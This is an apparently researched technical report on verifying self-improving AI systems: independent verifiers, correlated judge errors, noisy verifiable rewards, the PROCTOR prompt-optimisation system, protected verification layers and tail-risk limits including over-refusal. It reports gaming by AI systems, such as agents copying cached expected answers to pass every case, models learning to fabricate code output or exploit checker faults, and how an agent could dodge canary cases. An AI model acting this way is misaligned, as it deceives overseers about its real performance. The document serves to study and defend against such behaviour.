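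## What makes a verifier external

A gate can make up for a judge's errors only if its checks catch candidates that the judge overrates, and keep catching them while the proposer searches. A check that does this is an external verifier, and it must meet three conditions. Independence means that a bad candidate that the judge overrates is no more likely than other bad candidates to pass the verifier. Isolation means that the proposer can't alter the verifier or read its cases and answers, and neither can the candidate if it is an agent that can open files. Finality means that a candidate the verifier rejects stays rejected, however highly the judge scores it.

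Isolation and finality depend on how a developer installs a check, whereas independence depends mostly on the check itself. For example, the same test suite is isolated on a separate machine but not in a folder that the agent can edit.

| Check | Independent of the judge? | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes, unless the judge's model wrote them | Code that fails only on untested inputs |
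| Proof checker | Yes | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Schema check | Yes | Well-formed output with wrong content |
| Later real-world outcome | Yes, unless the judge influenced the outcome | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |
| Second language model | Partly | Text that persuades both models |
| Same model, new prompt | Hardly | Most of what fooled the judge |

Later outcomes usually arrive too late to decide on a candidate, so developers use them to reverse a change or to recalibrate the judge.

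### What shared errors cost

Suppose that the judge and a verifier each miss 10 per cent of bad candidates. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of bad candidates get past both. If they have the same blind spots, 10 per cent do, and the verifier adds nothing. With m for the miss rate and φ for the correlation between the misses,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m)$$

If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the judge and the verifier are both wrong in 4.5 per cent of cases. Once a proposer has found candidates that fool the judge, the verifier misses 45 per cent of them at this correlation, compared with 10 per cent if the errors are independent.

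When most proposals are bad, the correlation between the verifier's misses and the judge's largely determines what the gate lets through. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are real improvements that pass every check, and the judge alone lets through 95 of the 950 bad ones. Then 66 per cent of accepted candidates are bad. Adding a verifier whose misses are independent of the judge's reduces that to 16 per cent, but with a correlation of 0.39 it falls only to 46 per cent.

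The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. Kohli counted every departure from the human majority as an error and averaged the correlation φ̄ over all pairs of judges. The number of independent votes that k such judges are worth is

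$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

which gives about 2.2 for the nine judges. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 72.0 per cent and the best single judge's was 71.8 per cent. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. But a separate test on preferences between responses also gave about two effective votes.

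Choosing a model from another developer does not always reduce shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and at 0.34 across families, so a new prompt for the same family added little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar family effect on one data set, but on another, judges from the same family shared slightly fewer errors than judges from different families. A developer who wants to use a second model as a verifier therefore has to measure how strongly its errors correlate with the first model's, preferably on candidates already known to be bad.

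### Verifiers that grow lenient

A language model's error rate as a verifier also depends on what it did earlier in the same conversation. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) asked models to check step-by-step mathematical solutions. In some runs, the context included an exchange in which the model audited a different solution and then responded to a request to repair it. In control runs, the context included an equally long exchange on another kind of task. The request to check the current solution was identical in both.

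The earlier audit and repair reduced false alarms on solutions that human annotators had confirmed as correct. The reduction ranged from 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings. The models reported errors less often but did not get detectably better at telling correct solutions from faulty ones. This helped on balance, because most of the false alarms had no basis. In a hand check of 50 from one model, 41 were wrong.

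An acceptance gate has different priorities because it is meant to stop faulty candidates. With the main wording, the share of faulty solutions that the three models caught fell by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 percentage points compared with a fresh context. The last of these, Ministral-3-14B, missed 4.3 per cent instead of 3.1 per cent, an increase of more than a third. The evidence covers open-weight models on one benchmark. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also excluded two models that did not respond to changes in framing, and one of those moved the other way. A developer can avoid the problem by starting every check in an empty context, or measure the verifier's error rates in the context it will have in use.

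### Exact checks that are incomplete

Programs don't drift in this way, and arguments can't change their results. But they can check something narrower than the developer wanted. A unit test shows only that code works on the tested inputs. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, shows that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person or a model first had to translate the problem into that statement.

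*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such gaps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It found one for 18.4 per cent of sampled tasks in a single attempt and 28.5 per cent with repeated attempts. An audit of five formal-proof benchmarks found vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove. One system that translated answers into Lean and then proved them had a precision of 84.5 per cent, so about 15 per cent of the answers it approved were wrong despite valid proofs. On a logic benchmark, the checker examined only whether a model labelled the examples correctly. Models trained against it listed the labels instead of finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74 per cent of hard tasks.

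Adding tests closes some of these gaps but can also make the verifier reject correct programs. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests removed many false passes and rejected almost no correct programs. On another, the new tests caught a wrong program, but their inputs were so large that most correct solutions timed out. The remedy was to run each new suite on programs known to be correct and discard tests that rejected too many of them.

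### Noisy verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier's pass or fail as the training reward, which puts the verifier under heavy optimisation pressure. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a verifier by two error rates. The false-positive rate ρ₀ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false-negative rate ρ₁ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. With v for the verdict and v* for the truth, each either 1 or 0,

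$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid v^*] = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,v^*$$

The factor in brackets is the gap between the pass rates of correct and wrong answers. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Gupta and Joshi collected these measurements for mathematics:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Gap in pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
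| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The first two rows are for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the third is for a different set with artificially corrupted answers.

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting unfamiliar notation. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Language models more often accept wrong answers, and some cues make them do so much more frequently. Llama-3-70B accepted a lone symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer 80.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6.0 per cent for OpenAI's o1.

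An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5 per cent were correct. This figure is often cited, and Cai and colleagues' overview diagram gives it as a false-negative rate of 38 per cent, but it is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones. If a checker accepts 600 answers, all correct, and rejects 400, of which 154 are correct, its false-negative rate is 154 of the 754 correct answers, or 20 per cent.

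According to the equation, random errors shrink the training signal without reversing it, as long as the gap is positive. Cai and colleagues restore the signal by replacing each verdict with (v − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). For the language model in the table, a pass counts as 1.32 and a failure as −0.67, which average to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The correction assumes that the verifier's error rate is the same for all correct responses, and likewise for all wrong ones. An optimiser undermines that assumption by producing more of the responses that the verifier misjudges.

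Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and exploitable errors. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, using an exact checker to which they had added faults. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. A fault that rejected correct answers in one format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Faults that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker passed any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with the unaltered checker. When it passed any response containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, because the model learned to write code and invent its output.

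The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A trigger that was rare at first could still cause a collapse. In one comparison, a fault that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while the two-sided version produced more errors but caused only a plateau. Average accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore not enough to justify trusting a verifier under optimisation. A verifier that supplied the training reward should also not be used to decide acceptance afterwards.

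Training logs cannot reveal those faults either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response. The responses it accepts might all be correct, or some might be wrong. The training algorithm uses only the verdicts, which are the same in both cases, so the logs have the same distribution too. Any alarm based on the logs therefore goes off equally often in both cases. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the logs alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct responses. That guarantee requires correctness labels from outside the verifier, which audits can supply.

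### PROCTOR

PROCTOR, the system that Wahi built after the deleted rubric and similar failures, implements isolation and finality. It improves the prompts of agents that do work such as contract review, and divides the job among four components. A Critic diagnoses failures but may not write prompt text. An Optimizer drafts a patch but cannot run or apply it. A Teacher, also a language model, grades the patch, for example on whether it generalises or merely memorises cases. Only the Orchestrator can run evaluations, edit files and apply a patch, so no component both proposes and applies a change.

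Five layers of checks surround these roles:

1. Agents under test run in sandboxes without file tools or cached results.
2. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher have no tools, start afresh at each iteration and see only what the Orchestrator passes to them.
3. Mechanical checks refuse a patch that adds more than one example or, normally, more than two edits. They also refuse one that tells the agent to use outside tools, breaks the prompt's format or changes its declared output.
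4. The Orchestrator splits the cases once into training and held-out sets. It reads only the overall pass rate on the held-out set, never the individual failures.
5. Canary cases, which no honest agent can pass, reveal cheating.

Write S for the current prompt, p for a patch and S ⊕ p for the patched prompt. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the measured pass rate on the training cases. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if M(p) = T(p) = 1, and keeps it only if

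$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

The Teacher can therefore block a patch but cannot force one through, and its approval doesn't count as evidence that the patch works. Over about fifty iterations, Wahi counted 13 automatic refusals and reversals. Six of these involved patches that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

The first and last layers were a response to cheating. In early runs, agents found the expected answers in a workspace that held results of previous evaluations, and copied them to pass all 47 cases in a contract-analysis suite. Without file tools and cached results, the same agent passed 68.1 per cent. On five other suites, agents scored 100 per cent when they could read the answers and between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent when they could not. The cheating was discovered because one case mistakenly required the agent to report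 an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, but the cheating agents had passed the case. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. An agent that deliberately failed the planted cases would escape this check.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge by rewriting its instructions. Over six rounds, he compared its ratings of 54 code directories with reference ratings:

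| Round | Change | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for backend memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting the rubric had reached a plateau and that only a constraint on the order of the output helped. The results show the plateau more clearly than the size of the final improvement. The number of directories with exact matches was 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28 in successive rounds, so the last round gained five over the previous one and three over the original. Each round was run only once, and a model had supplied most of the reference ratings.

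PROCTOR does not always pass all three tests. In the two suites with free-form answers, a language model determines whether each case passes, so R depends on a learned judge. The Optimizer also receives the reason for each refusal and keeps it in memory for up to three attempts, so it can tailor a patch to the Teacher. The evidence is one author's field report on a single model family, with suites of 9 to 100 cases and no comparison of results with and without the layers. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, but the held-out gain was only two cases. Suites with fewer than 20 cases had no held-out set. The report is good evidence that these failures occur and that simple checks can catch them, but it cannot show how often.

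### Correcting a judge from outcomes

When the judge is the system being improved, the verifier needs labels that the judge did not produce. Software teams produce such labels in their normal work when tests pass or fail and when people merge or abandon changes. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) used these outcomes at Meta to rewrite the prompt of a judge that reviews code written by agents. A second model, the teacher, receives the judge's input and the outcome. It explains the outcome or, if nothing in that input explains it, drops the example from the training set.

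Shahidi and colleagues measured agreement with a coefficient that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. With test results as labels and no teacher, recalibrating the judge raised agreement from 0.36 to 0.60 on 85 held-out tasks. For a deployed agent that optimises code for speed, the labels were merge decisions, and agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 recent changes. The 95 per cent interval for that gain was 0.00 to 0.74. Most of the gain came from approving good changes. The new judge approved all 8 merged changes, up from 6, but rejected only 5 of the 9 abandoned ones, up from 4. On 16 older changes from an earlier workflow, the new judge did no better than chance, while the old one scored 0.50.

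Outcome labels can also be wrong, since people may abandon a good change because it duplicates another or because plans shift. To test whether the teacher could filter out such errors, Shahidi and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels at random. Filtering reduced the share of wrong labels from 25 to 20 per cent. The teacher was much better at spotting good changes mislabelled as failures than bad changes mislabelled as passes, and it kept 19 of 22 abandoned changes that had been mislabelled as passes. Keeping false passes is the more dangerous mistake for an acceptance gate, because it trains the judge to approve bad work. The teacher and the judge also came from the same model family, so only the outcomes are external in this method.

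In another experiment, neither the judge nor the teacher could see the hidden tests or a correct patch. The teacher dropped 12 of the 13 failures because it could not explain them, but it dropped none of the 72 passes. Engineers who were shown similar failures without being told the outcomes also missed nearly all of them, which suggests that the judge needed more information rather than a better prompt.

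Outcomes also stop being independent once the judge influences them. After deployment, the team deciding which changes to publish could see the judge's verdicts. If the judge wrongly rejected a change, the team could abandon it because of that verdict, and the outcome would then seem to confirm the rejection. Shahidi and colleagues checked for this and found that 36 of their 43 recent evaluation changes dated from before the verdicts were visible. The gain was slightly larger on those 36. A team that keeps recalibrating this way needs a steady supply of changes that people decide on without seeing the judge's verdict.

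### The protected verification layer

A system that can rewrite its own code could also rewrite the checks on its changes. In a Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, a program may modify itself only after proving that the modification is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and places everything the test relies on in a protected verification layer. Candidate modifications may change the model, the training procedure or the task code, but they may not change or bypass the evaluator, the access to confirmation data, the code that issues certificates or the record of how much of the permitted error probability earlier tests have used.

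That record needs protection because each test uses up part of a fixed allowance. A system that could restart the count after a failed test could keep testing until a bad candidate passed by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore require the loop to reserve each test's share before seeing any results, and to keep the record through crashes and restarts. The loop must also confirm that it installs the version it tested. A change to the evaluator or to the definition of quality needs a separate justification, because a certificate issued under the old rules doesn't cover it. Their guarantee assumes that the protected code works correctly, which the statistical method doesn't check.

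If the loop is improving the judge, the judge has to stay outside the protected layer, while the reference labels, the error measure and the code that reads the judge's ratings belong inside. A candidate can still exploit a fault in the protected code without altering it. For example, the prompt with the deleted rubric won without changing Wahi's test program. A protected evaluator therefore has to treat unreadable output as a failure.

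## Limits on severe errors

A limit on average cost can allow rare severe errors if costs are low enough in the other cases. Suppose candidate R has a cost of 100 in 1 per cent of cases and zero in the rest, while candidate F has a cost of 2 in half of its cases and zero in the rest. Both have a mean cost of 1, so any limit on the mean accepts both or rejects both. A Lagrangian penalty also deducts the same amount from each, so it gives training no reason to prefer F. If the developer defines any cost of 50 or more as a severe error and limits such errors to 0.5 per cent of cases, R fails because its rate is 1 per cent, and F passes because it makes no severe errors.

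Averages are suitable for losses that add up, such as minutes of editing, but not for a leaked password or a wrong drug dose, because no number of good answers makes up for one. Small tests can also miss severe errors. In 100 test cases, R has a 37 per cent chance of making no errors, which would give it a measured mean of zero. F's measured mean is nearly always between 0.8 and 1.2, so a gate that compares averages would then choose R.

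### Four forms of limit

The simplest limit caps the rate of a named error. With C for the cost of one output and t for the cost at which an error becomes severe, it requires

$$P(C \ge t) \le \alpha$$

A developer can count violations directly and cap each kind of error separately, but an error that costs 5,000 then counts the same as one that costs 50. The equivalent limit in finance applies to value at risk (VaR), the lowest cost that a chosen share of cases does not exceed. The choice of share can change the comparison. R looks safer at the 99 per cent level, where its VaR is 0 and F's is 2, but at 99.5 per cent R's VaR is 100.

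Training against a rate cap is hard because severe errors seldom turn up. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, 60 per cent of batches of 512 responses contain none, and those batches provide no signal about the error. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by learning to sample low-reward outputs more often. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead replaces the count of violations with a bound that uses the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost:

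$$P(C \ge t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (t-\mu)^2} \quad \text{for } t > \mu$$

At t = 50 the bound is 4 per cent for R and 0.04 per cent for F. The bound for R is four times its actual rate, but the two candidates can still be told apart. In the reported reinforcement-learning tests, only this method reliably met its limit in every environment. Its advantage depends on costs that also vary in ordinary cases, because if a sample from R contains no disaster, the measured mean and variance are both zero, and so is the bound.

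The Neyman–Pearson form suits a learned judge that sorts cases into two classes. Let e₀ be the share of dangerous cases that the judge lets through and e₁ the share of harmless cases that it blocks. The developer solves

$$\min\ e_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad e_0 \le \alpha$$

Minimising total errors weights the two error rates by how common each class is, so if one case in a hundred is dangerous, a judge that passes everything is 99 per cent accurate. A developer could instead weight each error by its severity, but Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, prefer a cap on the severe error rate where people cannot agree on the weights, or where setting them would be morally unacceptable, as with a missed cancer. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, use such a cap to choose prompts for judges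 that screen out attacks. The developer has to state whether the cap is a share of dangerous cases or of all traffic. If 1 per cent of traffic is dangerous and a judge misses 5 per cent of it, the missed cases are only 0.05 per cent of all traffic.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst cases. For the worst share u, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that

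$$\mathrm{CVaR}_u(C) = \min_{a}\left\{ a + \frac{1}{u}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ C-a)\big]\right\}$$

The value of a that minimises the expression is the VaR, so one minimisation gives both VaR and CVaR. Over the worst 1 per cent of cases, CVaR is 100 for R and 2 for F. Over the worst 5 per cent, R's disasters are averaged with harmless cases, so its CVaR drops to 20. Over the worst half, both candidates have the same CVaR, 2.

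CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same level. If the worst 1 per cent of outputs have an average cost below 50, at most 1 per cent of outputs can have a cost above 50. CVaR is also easier to minimise, because VaR can have many local minima. Unlike a rate cap, CVaR depends on how bad the severe errors are, provided the cost has a meaningful scale. If the cost is always 0 or 1 and the error rate p is no higher than u, CVaR equals p/u, so capping it is equivalent to capping the error rate. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximises the average reward of the worst responses instead of all responses.

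Stochastic dominance compares the candidate with a reference system at every level of cost. The candidate's costs must satisfy

$$P(C_{\text{cand}} > t) \le P(C_{\text{ref}} > t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

Dominance doesn't require the developer to choose a threshold. If F is the reference, R fails because it exceeds a cost of 50 more often than F does. If R is the reference, F also fails, because it exceeds a cost of 1 in half of its cases. Dominance therefore forbids trading one level of harm for another in either direction, which makes it the strictest of the four forms. Dominance is also relative, so a system that dominates a dangerous reference can still be dangerous.

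| Form | What the developer must choose | What it leaves unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Rate cap | A list of severe errors and a rate for each | How bad each severe error is |
| Neyman–Pearson | Two classes and a rate for the dangerous one | How many harmless cases the judge blocks |
| CVaR | A cost scale, a share of worst cases and a limit | Which kinds of error make up the worst cases |
| Stochastic dominance | A cost scale and a reference system | Harm that the reference already does |

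### RAD

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD) brings the dominance idea into language-model training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on average cost in Safe RLHF with a comparison of whole cost distributions. With Q(q) for the cost at quantile q and w for a weighting that integrates to one, they require

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{cand}}(q)\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa$$

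A uniform w counts all quantiles equally, while a CVaR weighting counts only the worst cases. The training program samples responses from both models, scores them with a learned cost model and estimates the quantiles. It computes gradients by solving a smoothed optimal-transport problem, which matches one model's costs to the other's, and updates a multiplier as in the primal-dual method.

This constraint is weaker than dominance, because it measures only the quantiles where the candidate improved. Take F as the reference and R as the candidate, with uniform weights. R improves on F by 2 between the 50th and 99th percentiles, so the integral is 0.98. R therefore meets a requirement of κ = 0.9, even though the worst 1 per cent of cases went from 2 to 100. In Chittepu and colleagues' theorem, the reduction in weighted risk equals the measured improvement minus the deterioration at other quantiles,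 so it is sure to reach κ only if there is no deterioration. They report that the deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges. In this example, putting all the weight on the worst 1 per cent would make R fail, because it shows no improvement there.

They tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with three training runs each. The cost model classed 55 per cent of the starting model's responses as safe. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained systems' responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training. Five of the weightings are shown here:

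| System | Safe responses, by the cost model | HarmBench wins and losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, uniform | 92% | 38.0% and 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 39.6% and 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% and 24.9% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% and 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% and 19.9% |

The gains come from weighting the tail, since the uniform version did no better than Safe RLHF. The CVaR version's lead on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between runs. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version reduced the cost of the worst cases but raised the average cost by about 12.5 points, so a limit on the average would have favoured Safe RLHF. The safety percentages come from the cost model that guided training, and GPT-4o-mini is another learned judge. No people rated the outputs, so the results are stronger evidence that the method changes the distribution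 of measured cost than that it prevents harm.

### Who decides what is severe

A limit on severe errors requires someone to decide which errors are severe. *LLM-as-a-Jury for Machine Translation Publishability Assessment* (Norris and Yanishevsky, 2026) describes an example from the translation company Smartling, which has to decide whether to publish machine translations that no person has edited. The paper calls a translation publishable if it contains no major or critical errors, however many minor ones it has. Professional linguists graded the errors using MQM, a standard catalogue of translation errors, and extra error types that matter to particular clients, such as replacing a brand name.

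The study used nine data sets of translations from English, one per target locale, covering logistics, IT and media, with 695 test segments in all. Three models from different developers judged each segment. A logistic regression combined their verdicts into a probability that the segment was publishable, and a cutoff turned that probability into a decision. Norris and Yanishevsky compared three prompts, one for the expected editing effort, one for a list of errors with their severity, and one for a direct verdict on publishability.

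The jury's macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two classes, ranged from 0.46 to 0.58 depending on the prompt and domain. Approving every segment would score about 0.46 if 85 per cent were publishable. The purpose-built prompt did worse than the error-listing prompt in all three domains, perhaps because the labels came from a similar error-listing process. Adding two fine-tuned models raised the share of publishable segments that the jury recognised by 20 percentage points in logistics and 24 in media. The jury usually matched or beat its best member, but it did worse in three of nine comparisons without fine-tuning.

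These juries would not meet a strict limit. If the reported precision refers to approved translations, as the label coding suggests, 13 to 19 per cent of the translations approved by the error-listing jury had a major or critical error. One reason is that Norris and Yanishevsky chose the cutoff to maximise macro-F1. A Neyman–Pearson cutoff on the same probabilities would cap the share of unpublishable translations that are approved, but fewer translations would be approved overall.

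They also did not measure how often the linguists agreed. They treat the linguists' grades as the definition of the task and argue that disagreement is lowest at the boundary between minor and major errors. This can work for a company whose clients accept its linguists' standards. But if another linguist would draw the line elsewhere, a certified error rate applies only under the first linguist's standard.

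Letting the judge decide severity is riskier. Wahi records a contract clause whose 36-month initial term and automatic renewal broke the governing rulebook's limits on contract length. The clause also contained a stray semicolon. The agent under test correctly flagged the term, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon. A human expert concluded that the judge had ranked a typo above a three-year lock-in. In another case, a software library contained production credentials and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and called the error handling defensive. Telling the judge to look more carefully would not have helped, because it had detected the fault but scored it as a strength. Wahi suggests writing an order of severity into the rubric, but lists the problem as open.

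If the judge supplies the cost scale, CVaR and dominance depend on its severity ratings even more than a rate cap does. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) studies tail limits where a machine's toxicity scores differ from human ones. Its experiments used an existing toxicity model in place of human annotators, so they test the statistical method but not its agreement with people. With a rate cap, people can list the severe errors before the search starts, and the judge or another check then only has to detect them. However, a severe error missing from the list counts as an ordinary one.

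### How many clean cases a limit requires

Let p be a candidate's true rate of severe errors, and let the test consist of n independent cases from the intended use. The probability that none of them contains a severe error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a candidate over the limit, p is greater than α, so the candidate gets through a test that allows no severe errors with probability below (1 − α)ⁿ. This probability must be at most δ, which gives

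$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

| Risk limit α | Clean cases needed at δ = 0.05 | At δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At δ = 0.05 the requirement is close to 3/α, so a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many cases.

In the Neyman–Pearson form, all these cases must belong to the dangerous class. Tong and colleagues give the example of a lung-cancer data set in which 31 of 181 patients have the rarer type. A 5 per cent cap on misclassifying that type requires 59 held-out patients who have it, nearly twice as many as the data set contains. If 1 per cent of a system's traffic is dangerous, finding 299 dangerous cases by random sampling takes about 29,900 requests. In the translation study, four of the nine data sets had fewer than 59 segments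 of any kind in the part reserved for fitting the jury, too few to support a 5 per cent limit for their language alone.

The true error rate can exceed the limit even when the observed rate does not. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each. For each data set, they chose the most permissive cutoff at which the observed error rate was at most 5 per cent. The true rate was over 5 per cent in about half of the data sets, and cross-validation did no better.

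The zero-failure test avoids this mistake but rejects many good candidates. A candidate with a severe-error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the 1 per cent limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing, which requires 299 cases without a severe error. To pass 95 per cent of the time, its rate must be about 0.017 per cent. Allowing one severe error in 473 cases gives the same protection at δ = 0.05 and raises the chance of passing at a 0.5 per cent error rate to 32 per cent. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the calculation to any number of observed errors. If reviewers overlook a fifth of severe errors, the zero-failure test for the 1 per cent limit needs 373 cases with no recorded severe error instead of 299.

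A limit on CVaR requires more evidence than a rate cap. Suppose only severe errors have a cost, which can be as high as M. After 299 clean cases, a severe-error rate of almost 1 per cent is still possible, so the worst 1 per cent of outputs could cost nearly M on average. Showing that this average is at most a tenth of M takes 2,995 clean cases. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) gives a general method for choosing prompts by upper bounds on measures such as the mean or VaR.

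A developer can require zero severe errors in a test, but no sample can show that the true rate is zero. With α = 0, (1 − α)ⁿ equals 1 for any n, so it never falls to δ. A test of 2,995 cases with no severe errors supports a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. For a service with a million outputs a day, that still allows almost 1,000 severe errors daily. To rule out an error completely, a developer needs to check every output. For example, a program that blocks any output containing a known password prevents that leak as long as it works, but it does not block paraphrased secrets.

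### Over-refusal

Critics of hard limits expect them to produce systems that refuse too much, since a system that declines every request never gives a harmful answer. The simulation above shows how sharply refusals can rise as the limit tightens. Suppose a judge's safety scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 for dangerous cases and 2 for harmless ones. If both classes are equally common, the cutoff that minimises total errors misclassifies 16 per cent of each. Capping the share of dangerous cases let through at 5 per cent means blocking 36 per cent of the harmless ones. A 1 per cent cap blocks 63 per cent, and a 0.1 per cent cap blocks 86 per cent.

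Labelling errors make this worse. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) finds that a standard Neyman–Pearson method can become extremely conservative when labels are noisy, making few errors of the capped type but many of the other. Suppose a tenth of the cases labelled as attacks are ordinary harmless requests. A filter that blocks every real attack and passes every harmless request will appear to miss 10 per cent of attacks. To bring that apparent rate down to 5 per cent, it has to block half of the mislabelled requests, which means blocking about half of all harmless traffic.

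Reducing severe errors further below the limit earns nothing, so the objective penalises needless refusal if the score counts a refusal as a failure. A learned judge may not count it that way, so developers can add a separate cap on refusals of harmless requests. Some refusals, such as withholding emergency medical advice, may also belong on the list of severe errors. It may then be impossible to meet both caps, in which case the developer keeps the incumbent and knows that the judge cannot support both.

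The better remedy is a more accurate judge. If the average scores in the simulation were 4 apart instead of 2, the 1 per cent cap would block 4.7 per cent of harmless cases instead of 63. RAD's results also suggest that stricter control of the tail need not reduce helpfulness much. The VaR, CVaR and linear weightings scored lower than Safe RLHF on the learned helpfulness measure, but the other four scored about the same as it did. The objection is therefore strongest against a limit that is too strict for the judge's accuracy or covers a long list of minor faults. A developer can reduce refusals by restricting hard limits to the few errors that nobody would accept in exchange for better answers, and controlling the rest on average.

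## Certifying a candidate on held-out data

The number of clean cases needed for a risk limit is valid only if the developer chose the candidate before looking at those cases. Developers usually have many candidates, and the one that passes may have passed by luck. Suppose twenty candidates all exceed the limit and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test. If their results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes.

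A two-stage procedure avoids this. The developer splits the data, searches for a good candidate on one part, and tests the result once on the other. The gate accepts the candidate if the held-out test shows, with confidence 1 − δ, that it stays within the limit. This result is the candidate's certificate. Otherwise the gate abstains and the developer keeps the incumbent. The search can use any method, including a poor judge. That would lead to worse candidates and more abstentions, but the probability of accepting a candidate over the limit would still be at most δ.

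### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned this procedure into a general framework. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when the solution violates the constraint. For a limit α on the severe-error rate R, g is R − α. Only D is random, so the condition limits how often the algorithm returns a bad solution.

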